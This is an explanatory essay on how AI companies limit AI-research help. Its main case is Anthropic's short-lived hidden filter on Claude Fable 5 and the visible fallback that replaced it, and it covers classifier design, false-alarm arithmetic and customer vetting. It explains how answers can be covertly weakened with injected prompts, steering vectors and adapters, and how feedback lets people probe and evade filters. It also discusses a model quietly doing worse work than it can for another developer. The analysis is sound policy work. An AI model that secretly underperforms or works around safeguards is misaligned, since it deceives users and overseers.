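# Restricting access to AI research assistance instead of weakening the model

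## What is being restricted, and where can the limit be placed?

AI models can now do much of the work that goes into making better AI models, and the companies that sell access to them have to choose how much of that help to offer. A company can withhold some of it in two ways. An access restriction leaves the skill in the model but limits who may use it or for what purpose. Skill suppression makes the model itself worse at the work, through its training data, its training method or later changes to the finished model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has done both. It put a filter on certain requests to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it suppressed some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, before the model's release in November.

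AI development work is the research and engineering that makes AI models more capable. It includes designing the architecture (the arrangement of a model's parts), gathering and cleaning the training text, writing the code that spreads one training run over thousands of chips, tuning that code to the chips, and running small experiments to find out which changes justify a large run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives the examples of pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of accelerators, the specialised chips on which models train. Much of this work is programming, so a model that programs well is useful for it.

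Some people want AI research to go more slowly, either in general or at particular companies. They worry that a model that speeds up AI research will help produce a successor that speeds it up further, leaving safety researchers and lawmakers less time to react to each generation. The evaluation group METR compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, listed AI research by AI as a threat to watch for.

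AI has sped up AI research more over the course of 2026. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged its best model far from able to fully automate AI research. METR (2026) replied in a review that research could speed up substantially well before that point. In June, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its own pace attributable to AI. By November, METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

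In Section 6.1 of the February report, Anthropic wrote that by building powerful models it may help other developers build theirs sooner. They can train a model on Claude's outputs so that it acquires some of Claude's abilities, a practice known as distillation. They can also learn Anthropic's methods from leaks or infer them by studying its models. And they benefit from the increased investment and supply of computing power that follow an AI company's success. So a company could keep the direct risks of its own models low and still speed up others that build equally dangerous models "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

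That list does not include a customer who asks Claude to write training code. Anthropic added this route in June, when it cited Section 6.1 as the motive for the Fable 5 filter. Its first wording, which a critic quoted in full in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), referred to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The extension is reasonable enough, because a model that writes good training code for a rival helps that rival more directly than a rise in chip supply does.

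However, Anthropic was not sure that acceleration is bad, and gave reasons on both sides in a footnote to Section 6.1. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not enough to be very dangerous, less time to practise safety measures, and less time for the rest of the world to adapt or regulate. On the other hand, it may preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It also makes very advanced AI more likely to arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could be even faster. Because the point about democracies concerns who is ahead, it could justify withholding help from some developers but not slowing all of them.

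### Three aims that come apart

A developer may want to deny help to particular rivals, slow the whole field, or restrain its own use of its models. People tend to conflate these aims in public debate, and Anthropic did too, to some extent. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic expressed concern about the overall pace of AI development and, a few lines later, said it did not want to speed up "the actors most willing to violate these terms", meaning the terms of service that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

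Taken strictly, the argument about commensurate safeguards supports denying help only to competitors whose safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's. But a filter that detects a kind of work cannot distinguish these competitors from more careful ones, so in practice the restriction is broader than the argument supports.

Neither motive leads Anthropic to restrict itself. In February it reported that its staff widely used its best model, including for research and for training models, and they get new frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) before customers do. In the same report, Anthropic argued for staying in front because a leading developer can work out safety practices under commercial pressure, show other companies and lawmakers that they are affordable, and speak about the risks with some authority. It added that there are limits to what it would do to keep this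 position. Still, a company that reasons this way has a lasting motive to exempt itself from any slowdown. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, an Italian news report on the November release, bluntly contrasted the chief executive's suggestion of slowing down with the company's continued release of stronger models.

A measure can therefore serve one aim and fail another. Suppose a company blocks every outside request for training code but lets its own researchers use the model freely. It denies help to its rivals but doesn't restrain itself, and it slows the field only to the extent that those rivals lack an equally good model. If the company instead forbids its own staff to hand training experiments to the model but keeps selling the model to anyone, it restrains itself while its rivals speed up. Removing the skill from every copy of the model would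 further all of these aims to some degree, but safety researchers would also lose the use of that skill.

### How a model reaches its users

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights start out random. In the first and largest stage of training, pretraining, the developer's software runs enormous amounts of text through the model, has it predict each next piece, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Anthropic described the pretraining data for Fable 5 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In the next stage, post-training, the developer uses smaller, more selective sets of examples, and often automatically scored practice tasks, to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Fine-tuning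 is similar further training on a fairly small set of examples, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

The finished weights are stored on servers that belong to the developer or to a cloud company. A customer types a request into an app, or the customer's own software sends one through a programming interface (an API). The servers compute an answer and send back only that answer, so the customer never holds the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer instead publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and change them.

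Much AI development work now goes through agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools. An agent reads files, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, for hours or days. Punto Informatico described a demonstration in which an engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and the task of designing an operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. Agents complicate any limit on requests because one instruction from a person can turn into many thousands of small steps, few of which need to mention the overall purpose.

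The idea of controlling access through a server is older than these models. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers stop releasing copies of powerful systems and instead offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with them, so that dangerous abilities stay out of general reach while safe uses continue. This requires the developer to control what people do with the system and to stop them from escaping that control by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane contrasted vetting users with removing text from the training data, and he addressed the objection that such gatekeeping centralises power. In a shorter account, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he described how to share a model as a dilemma that AI laboratories increasingly face.

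### One request, seven places for a limit

A limit can apply to the training data, the training process, the model's weights, individual requests, accounts, customer organisations, or the developer's own staff.

An engineer might ask a model for a faster kernel, a short low-level program that runs directly on an accelerator and performs one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Training a large model consists mostly of repeating such operations. If one kernel takes up 30 per cent of a training run and the new version is one and a half times as fast, that work now takes 20 per cent of the original run time, and the run finishes 10 per cent sooner. On a 90-day run, that saves nine days with the same chips.

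The engineer might work for a hospital that trains a model to read its own scans, a safety laboratory that needs to repeat an experiment on hundreds of small models, or a rival that is preparing its next frontier model. All three can buy the same chips, and multiplying tables of numbers is the same task for each of them, so the request and the code that answers it could be identical word for word. The cases differ in who she is, how many chips the kernel will run on, and what the resulting model will do, but she doesn't have to include any of that in the request.

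The developer can remove kernel code and chip manuals from the training data before training starts. If the removal works, the hospital, the laboratory and the rival all get slow or faulty code. It may work only in part, because a model that has learned general programming and mathematics already knows much of what it needs to write kernel code.

The developer can limit the model more precisely during training. It can leave out practice tasks that would improve the model's kernel writing, or stop rewarding progress on them, so that the engineer gets a competent kernel instead of an excellent one. Fable 5.2 is an example of this approach. The developer could also train the model to decline requests to write kernels, which is closer to an access restriction because the skill stays in the weights and a cleverly disguised request may still bring it out.

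After training, the developer can alter the weights to weaken the skill, with the same indiscriminate effect as before. It can also guard them against theft, as eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison committed to do. Guarding the weights doesn't itself restrict the engineer's request, but all the later limits depend on it. If she has her own copy, she can run it without any filter and fine-tune it on kernel code until a weakened skill comes back.

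A limit can be placed on each request. An automatic check called a request classifier sorts requests, or the model's answers before they are sent, into allowed and restricted kinds. If either is restricted, the engineer gets a refusal or, as with the Fable 5 filter, a fallback answer from a less capable model. The classifier has only the text to go on, so it will tend to treat the hospital and the rival alike. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author asked friends in AI safety whether their projects would trigger the filter. Almost none could tell, since work on safer training methods or on the inner workings of models uses much of the same code as restricted work. Anthropic maintained that its classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

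The developer can learn more by looking at the whole account. Usage monitoring, which examines many requests and sessions together, may show that the kernel request came between questions about medical image formats, or after two weeks of work on spreading a training run over 20,000 chips. But the engineer probably gets her kernel the first time she asks, so she would already have the code if the developer later closed her account because the pattern looked wrong.

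A developer can place the limit at the level of the customer organisation. Customer vetting means checking who a customer is and what the work is for, and a trusted access programme offers customers who pass the check abilities that the public does not get. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and that organisations apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards in those two fields. A similar scheme for AI development could give the hospital and the safety laboratory their kernel and refuse the rival. This is the first place on the route where identical requests can get different answers from the start. The scheme works only if the hospital is what it claims to be and does not share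 its access.

Filters, account checks and vetting restrict outside users but not the developer's own engineers. Under internal-only deployment, where a company keeps a model for its own staff and systems, outside engineers cannot ask the model for a kernel at all, while an engineer at the company gets the best one it can write. The company could limit her too, for example by rationing the chips that agents may use for experiments or by requiring a senior colleague's approval before an agent starts a training run. Monitoring alone would not limit her. In February Anthropic had automated monitoring on a large majority of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, but this was a safeguard against models that misbehave and does not slow research that goes well. Skill suppression would affect her only if the company kept no stronger version for itself. Such versions can exist. Mowshowitz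 noted that before the November release METR tested an early version of the 5.2 model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic put on sale.

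## How does a filter on AI development requests work?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with automatic checks for four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier model development. When a cybersecurity or biology check triggered, the user saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in the first version of the system card that the safeguards on frontier development "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic's software would make the answers less useful.

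### The hidden version

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, preserves wording that has since been replaced. In that wording, Anthropic gave prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of how it could weaken an answer. A server can apply any of them to one request without affecting the next, so other customers still get the full model.

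Prompt modification is the simplest option. Software on the server can add to or rewrite the user's request before it reaches the model. For example, it might add an instruction to suggest only standard textbook methods. The user doesn't see the added text. This costs almost nothing, but the model may mention the instruction in its answer.

A steering vector works inside the model, where each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as its input. To make the vector, researchers can run the model on many texts that have some property and many that lack it, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result roughly represents the property. If the server adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing, the answer shifts towards the property. A developer could in principle use expert training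 code as one group and mediocre training code as the other, then shift answers towards the mediocre kind. A larger multiple produces a stronger shift, but too large a multiple makes the text incoherent, and even a moderate one can have unintended effects.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In LoRA, a common form, the extra weights make up two thin tables whose product is added to a large table of the model's weights. A large table of 10,000 by 10,000 holds 100 million weights. Thin tables of 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000 hold 320,000 in total, about a third of one per cent as many. A server can keep the extra weights in memory and apply them only to flagged requests. The developer might train them on deliberately unambitious answers about training infrastructure. This borrows a technique from skill suppression, but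 the original weights keep the full skill, which remains available for requests the classifier does not flag.

Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or one request in 3,300, and to leave the model's behaviour otherwise almost unchanged. It expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so nearly all the weakened responses would have gone to a few customers. If these organisations made up exactly 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably send more traffic than the average customer, which would make the share smaller, but some could still have received weakened responses regularly in their work.

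### Two days later

The policy lasted two days. On 11 June Anthropic apologised and told WIRED that it would make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, reproduced the statement along with a longer explanation from Anthropic's account for developers. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did, and users would see each time this happened.

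Anthropic revised the system card the same day and recorded the change in its changelog. It removed a word that had marked these safeguards as different in nature from the others. It kept a section on "model welfare" concerns about the first version, meaning concerns for the model's own possible interests. In that section's heading, Anthropic still calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which fits the aim of denying help to rivals better than that of slowing the whole field.

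Probably few customers saw the visible version at first. Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. When Anthropic explained the model's return, it described a new classifier meant to block a reported way around the cybersecurity safeguards and did not mention the dispute over AI development requests.

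### What sets off the filter and what happens next

Anthropic describes the current arrangement in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, Fable 5's September successor. Classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, as well as the latest message. An agent that opens a folder of training code could therefore set off the filter even if the person who started it typed nothing about AI development.

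Anthropic describes the restricted area as narrow. Its examples are infrastructure for distributed training, accelerator design, and writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic doesn't define "non-standard" there, but the wording suggests that the filter mostly allows kernels for widely sold graphics chips but not for the custom chips of large technology companies. If so, the kind of chip would be a rough clue to who is asking, and a hospital or university would seldom trigger this part of the filter. The examples in the June system card included pretraining pipelines but not kernels, though the scope may not have changed, since both lists consist only of examples.

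In the apps, Claude reruns a blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same check again, because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

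In the programming interface, by contrast, the server blocks the request by default and returns a reason, with a category that the customer's software can read. Developers can write code to retry on another model, or they can opt in to a fallback on Anthropic's servers. A blocked request still returns the code 200, which normally means success on the web, along with a stop reason. A program that checks only for error codes could therefore mistake a refusal for an empty or unfinished answer. If an agent is working overnight, one unhandled refusal can halt the job.

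How much the filter withholds depends on which model answers instead. In June this was Opus 4.8. Anthropic's later help page lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, but gives no model for AI development. According to a second help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has a similar filter for frontier development and falls back to Opus 5, which has no such filter. Any customer can therefore ask Opus 5 about distributed training and get the best answer it can give. The filter withholds only the newer models' advantage over Opus 5, which may be large for hard problems and close to nothing for routine ones.

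If a check stops a request before the model has produced any output, the customer still pays for the request when the check is for biology, distillation or frontier development, but not when it is for cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. The customer pays extra for the fallback answer at the second model's price, minus a credit for text that model has to process from scratch.

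Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At the Fable 5.1 price listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, a blocked request that included 200,000 tokens of code and conversation would cost two dollars before any discount for stored text. That is a trivial amount for one request, but a laboratory whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filter pays for each blocked request without getting an answer.

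### Does Fable 5.2 still have the filter?

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept the filter on Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The product page lists safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, with fallback models for each, but does not mention frontier development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise mentions Fable's safeguards in those two fields. Anthropic even advertises the model for machine-learning research, including running ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributed.

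The safeguards section of Fable 5.2's product page doesn't mention the filter, but that is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it once it had limited the model's AI research skills in training. The section also leaves out distillation, even though Fable 5.2 has Anthropic's strongest protections against distillation so far, according to Help Net Security.

The reason for a filter remains even with the weaker training. Help Net Security also reported that Anthropic said Fable 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 at optimising kernels and improving model architectures. Anthropic filters frontier development requests to Opus 5.5. If it considers that level of skill worth restricting there, it has the same reason to restrict it in Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have decided that adding a filter to the training change was not worth the false alarms, or it may use both.

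Customers can tell when the filter has blocked a request, at least if it is still designed to make blocks visible. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, Anthropic explains that the API still returns safeguard blocks as refusals. On Fable 5, such a refusal included its category.

### Inside a request classifier

A request classifier is usually a model itself, much smaller than the one it guards. Its developer trains it on examples labelled as allowed or restricted until it can give a new text a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely the text is to be restricted. The classifier then stops requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more restricted requests but also stops more harmless ones. Better training can help the classifier catch more restricted requests while stopping fewer harmless ones.

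For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic created training examples by writing a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and having a model turn it into many sample conversations. They were concerned with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a list for AI development might permit coursework on small networks and forbid help with a training run across thousands of accelerators. Their system used one classifier on the request and another on the answer as the model wrote it, so that the server could stop an answer partway. It increased the computation needed to run the model by almost 24% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

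Both figures are high for a company that serves millions of people. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers lowered them by changing what each check examines and how often the compute-heavy checks run.

A probe is the check in the new system that uses the least compute. It multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a single score. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has to produce those activations anyway. It can also detect how the model has interpreted a request, which may be more informative than the wording.

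A lightweight check runs on all traffic and forwards suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together because an answer can look harmless without the question. The first check can be oversensitive, since a false alarm only leads to a closer look. If the larger classifier costs a fifth as much to run as the guarded model, applying it to every exchange would add 20% to the running cost. If the first check forwards only one exchange in twenty, the larger classifier adds 1%.

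The researchers reported that their full system used a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier applied to every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it.

AI development requests are harder to filter than weapons requests because far more people write training code for ordinary work than ask for help with nerve agents, and scale is often what separates a restricted project from an allowed one. Anthropic counts frontier development among its most accurate categories, although one would expect more false alarms there than in the weapons case. This may be because Anthropic defined the restricted area narrowly enough to exclude most ambiguous work, as the phrase about non-standard chips suggests. Such a narrow definition would also exclude some work that would help a rival.

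The June system card contains little about how Anthropic built this filter. However, Anthropic has a separate billing rule for requests that it blocks after the model has started to respond, so at least some of its checks must run while the model is writing.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if the requests it is meant to catch are rare enough. In a made-up example, customers send a million requests, of which 300 are for restricted AI development work. The filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 270 restricted requests and about 1,000 permitted ones, so nearly four in five flags are false alarms.

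The filter then flags 270 of the 300 restricted requests and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,700 requests, or about 1,000. Only about one in five of the roughly 1,270 flags is therefore correct. A flagged customer in this example is probably innocent, though a person who reads that the filter wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand may well assume that the customer is probably a rival.

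The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the catch rate. If the filter caught all 300 restricted requests, still only 23% of its flags would be correct. Fewer false alarms change the result much more:

| Share of other requests wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 35% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 73% |
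| 0.003% | about 30 | 90% |

Anthropic's forecast for the hidden version fits near the bottom of this table, if at all. A measure that affects 0.03% of traffic flags 300 requests per million, rightly or wrongly. Its false-alarm rate therefore cannot be much above 0.03%, even if every flag is a mistake. For 270 of the 300 flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.003%. The forecast alone does not show how many flags Anthropic expected to be correct, because the 300 could also be 50 requests from rivals and 250 from bystanders.

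Agents make false alarms more troublesome. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 harmless requests during a job, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that the filter stops at least one of them is 63%. If the false alarm rate is 0.003%, that chance falls to 3%. Real errors, however, cluster in the work of people who write code that resembles the restricted kind, so the filter would never stop most agents but would constantly stop a few. An average over all customers therefore understates the problem for an academic group that studies distributed training.

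More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* soon after the launch. That figure covers all the visible safeguards together, and the cybersecurity and biology checks probably account for most of the sessions that did involve a fallback. It cannot be compared directly with the 0.03%, which is a share of traffic, not sessions.

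### The case for hiding a limit, and the case against

Anthropic argued for the hidden version even as it withdrew it, in an explanation that Willison reproduced. It wrote that people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly "with very few false positives".

A visible filter may need to be broader than a hidden one, because it gives people trying to evade it feedback on every attempt. The developer can compensate by restricting a wider range of requests than it is concerned about, so that a request must differ greatly from the forbidden kind to get through. Harmless requests then trigger the filter too. If evaders cannot tell when the filter has caught them, the developer can restrict a narrower range, and fewer innocent people are affected.

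The amount of feedback that hiding removes depends on the task. An engineer who gets a kernel from the model can time it within minutes and compare it with one from a competing model, so a weakened answer would soon look suspicious. Advice about a model's architecture is much harder to judge, since she might need an expensive series of training runs to find out that it was mediocre. Hiding therefore works best against evaders when the quality of an answer is hard to measure, but an honest user who has triggered the filter by mistake is also least likely to notice in those cases, and could use weeks of computing time on the bad advice.

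Visible filters can also become narrower over time. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. The drop in blocks doesn't prove that the filters became more accurate, since they could also be missing more harmful requests. But it does suggest that the main advantage of hidden limits was that they could be ready sooner, which matches Anthropic's explanation for choosing them. The company could have avoided much of the dilemma by releasing Fable 5 later, or by releasing it without this filter until a visible one was ready.

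One disadvantage of hiding blocks from users is that they can't report the mistaken ones. Anthropic asks users to send feedback when a block seems unrelated to the restricted categories, and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. Without such reports, the developer has to find its mistakes by itself, using the same data and assumptions that produced them. A low measured false-alarm rate is also less convincing when the people wrongly flagged had no chance to object.

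The loss of trust affects many more people than the filter does. The system card described the policy, but Anthropic did not tell users when it was applied. Every customer who worked on machine learning could therefore know that some answers were deliberately worse, but not which ones. Because language models often give poor answers for ordinary reasons, any poor answer about training code might be a mistake or might be deliberate. A researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at such work might have unknowingly measured the weakened version. If Anthropic had visibly blocked the same 0.03% of traffic, users would have had no reason to suspect that answers in the other 99.97% had been weakened.

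Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, made the same distinction. It found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters oversensitive and frustrating, but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with the company's stated views. It called the frontier development safeguards the damaging part of the story. Willison welcomed the end of the invisible version and thought dropping the whole category would be even better.

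In its system card, Anthropic considers the danger that a model with bad aims might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. A hidden filter would have looked much the same from outside, because the model would have appeared to help another developer while quietly doing worse work than it could. The motive is different, and a person at Anthropic chose the behaviour. But an engineer at the other company who noticed the poor work could not have told whether a policy or a malfunction had caused it. If she had reported it, Anthropic would have had to either explain the filter to her or let her keep looking for a fault in the model.

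## How could customers be vetted for AI development work?

By vetting customers, a developer can distinguish a hospital from a rival AI company even when both send the same request, because it also knows who each customer is, who owns it and what it is building. Developers usually combine vetting with a classifier that filters requests, which they keep running for the public and relax for accounts that have passed the checks. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for cybersecurity and biology, so a programme for AI development work could build on those examples.

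### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a procedure for security professionals whose work keeps triggering the cybersecurity filter. First, an owner or administrator of the account applies on behalf of the whole organisation. Approval covers only that account, so a company with three accounts has to apply three times.

The applicant then proves their identity with a physical passport or another government photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, which makes a stolen document harder to use. An organisation also provides its legal name, address and business registration number, which a reviewer can look up in a public register.

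A registration number shows that a company exists, but not who controls it. Banks face the same problem, and their "know your customer" checks trace the people who ultimately own a business. In September 2025 Anthropic similarly began to consider ownership, barring companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from regions where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. Such a rule is easy to apply to a company with a public list of large shareholders, but much harder to apply to one owned through a chain of private funds.

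Every applicant then states its purpose by describing its security work, and those who want stronger access must provide evidence. A security testing firm can point to a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without such a credit needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and either a client reference or a redacted contract or report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with someone other than the applicant, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks are possible because security testing is an established profession with examinations and accreditation bodies, but people who write training code have no obvious equivalent.

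Security conditions protect against someone else using an approved account. For the stronger tiers, Anthropic requires logins that resist phishing, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. It also restricts API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use the model, because a stolen key works for whoever holds it. Applicants attest that they meet these conditions, so Anthropic relies partly on their word.

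Once a company is approved, an administrator on most business accounts assigns access to particular workspaces or roles. The two upper tiers allow at most 75 and 25 users. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Approved organisations may use the model only on their own systems unless they get separate approval to serve clients. In one permitted arrangement, the organisation's staff run the model and the client receives a finished report, but never sends the model a prompt or sees its raw output.

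Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one. It can narrow or withdraw access later if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A developer could also give each approval an end date, tie it to one project, or ask for new evidence when a customer's ownership changes.

To detect violations, Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for identity checks in biology, explains why vetting needs this kind of follow-up. An initial identity check cannot detect a customer who later drifts into misuse. A developer that monitors accounts without knowing who is behind them may find misuse but cannot attribute it to anyone.

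### The programmes that exist

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a short list of 50 organisations so that they could find and repair software flaws. In June it widened the project to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reported.

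The Cyber Verification Program is open to a much larger group. Its Defense tier accepts individuals as well as organisations and covers work such as analysing malicious software. Red Team access lets organisations develop attacks for authorised tests. Specialized access, the top tier, is for teams that test power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing Glasswing members move into the top tier without a new review for current models.

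Anthropic and OpenAI have separate access programs for biology. In August, Fable 5 still passed professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for drug development. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have an OpenAI service agreement. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before giving them a less restricted version of its services.

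OpenAI also runs a programme for security researchers, Trusted Access for Cyber. Some researchers complained that they did not understand what kind of access they had received, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. RUSI asked who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do about a refusal.

Anthropic's October guidance lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including doubts about who it is, a risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. Refused applicants have little recourse. They can apply again after seven days, but the new application goes to the same company that rejected them.

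No developer appears to offer a vetting programme for AI development work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs applicants to the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes. Approval for cybersecurity loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. A tester with the highest level of access who asked Opus 5.5 for restricted help with distributed training should therefore face the same filter as any other customer.

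### Why a rival would pass the checks

Good and bad purposes can look alike in biology too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. It also describes how scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom. A filter may not be able to distinguish a vaccine maker's question about growing a pathogen from the same question asked by someone planning an attack. Vetting helps because the vaccine maker has a business registration, a biosafety committee and years of public work, which the attacker probably lacks and would usually find hard to fake.

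A rival AI developer is a legitimate business with a registered office, a real security team and a lawful reason to want faster training code. It would probably meet the criteria of the Cyber Verification Program better than a university group, whose students use their own laptops and have never had a background check. If Anthropic made every check stricter, it would exclude more universities but still not the rival.

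The developer needs a criterion other than the applicant's honesty, and the right one depends on the developer's aim. A careful competitor should pass if the aim is to avoid helping companies with weak safeguards, but not if it is to slow the whole field. A developer that only wants to protect its lead would look at how close the applicant is to catching up. No application form can be neutral between these aims, so applicants would have to guess which one the developer had chosen unless it said so publicly.

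Large companies are harder to sort because they do many kinds of work at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services and work with Anthropic in Project Glasswing, and all three also develop their own AI models. Anthropic could approve a single team, as it already can in cybersecurity, but AI development work is easier for other teams to reuse. A security team's main product is often a list of flaws in one system, which is of limited use elsewhere, while a fast kernel is useful to anyone with the same chips. If a medical imaging team adds one to the company's shared code library, colleagues who train a frontier model could use it the next day.

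The amount of computing power a customer uses may be a better guide than its stated purpose. Suppose a university group trains a model on 64 chips for 30 days, or 1,920 chip-days. A rival AI developer that trains on 20,000 chips for 90 days uses 1.8 million chip-days, more than 900 times as many. The model's developer could set a limit almost anywhere between the two without judging anyone's motives. Chips differ in speed, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. However, a developer that sells access to a model cannot see how many chips its customers have. It can ask them, but the customers it most wants to exclude have the strongest reason to give a low number.

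Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies carry out know-your-customer checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, and report high-risk customers to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department had not adopted it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Even if adopted, the rule would have revealed little about companies that train in their own data centres, as several of the largest developers do.

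Vetting for AI development also differs from vetting for security testing because the reviewer is more likely to be a competitor. A young AI company would have to describe its research plans to Anthropic to show that its purpose is harmless. If the programme had the same data rules as the one for cybersecurity, Anthropic would also retain the company's requests, which might include its training code. Some of the most innocent applicants would reasonably refuse. An independent body could examine the plans and tell Anthropic only whether the applicant qualified. It would need people who understand frontier training and don't work for anyone involved in it, and there aren't many of them.

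### The rule against building competing models

Anthropic's commercial terms already forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training a competing AI model. OpenAI's terms similarly ban using its models' output to develop competing models. Such a clause gives the developer legal grounds to close an account, and it lets the developer ask applicants to promise not to compete instead of trying to predict whether they will.

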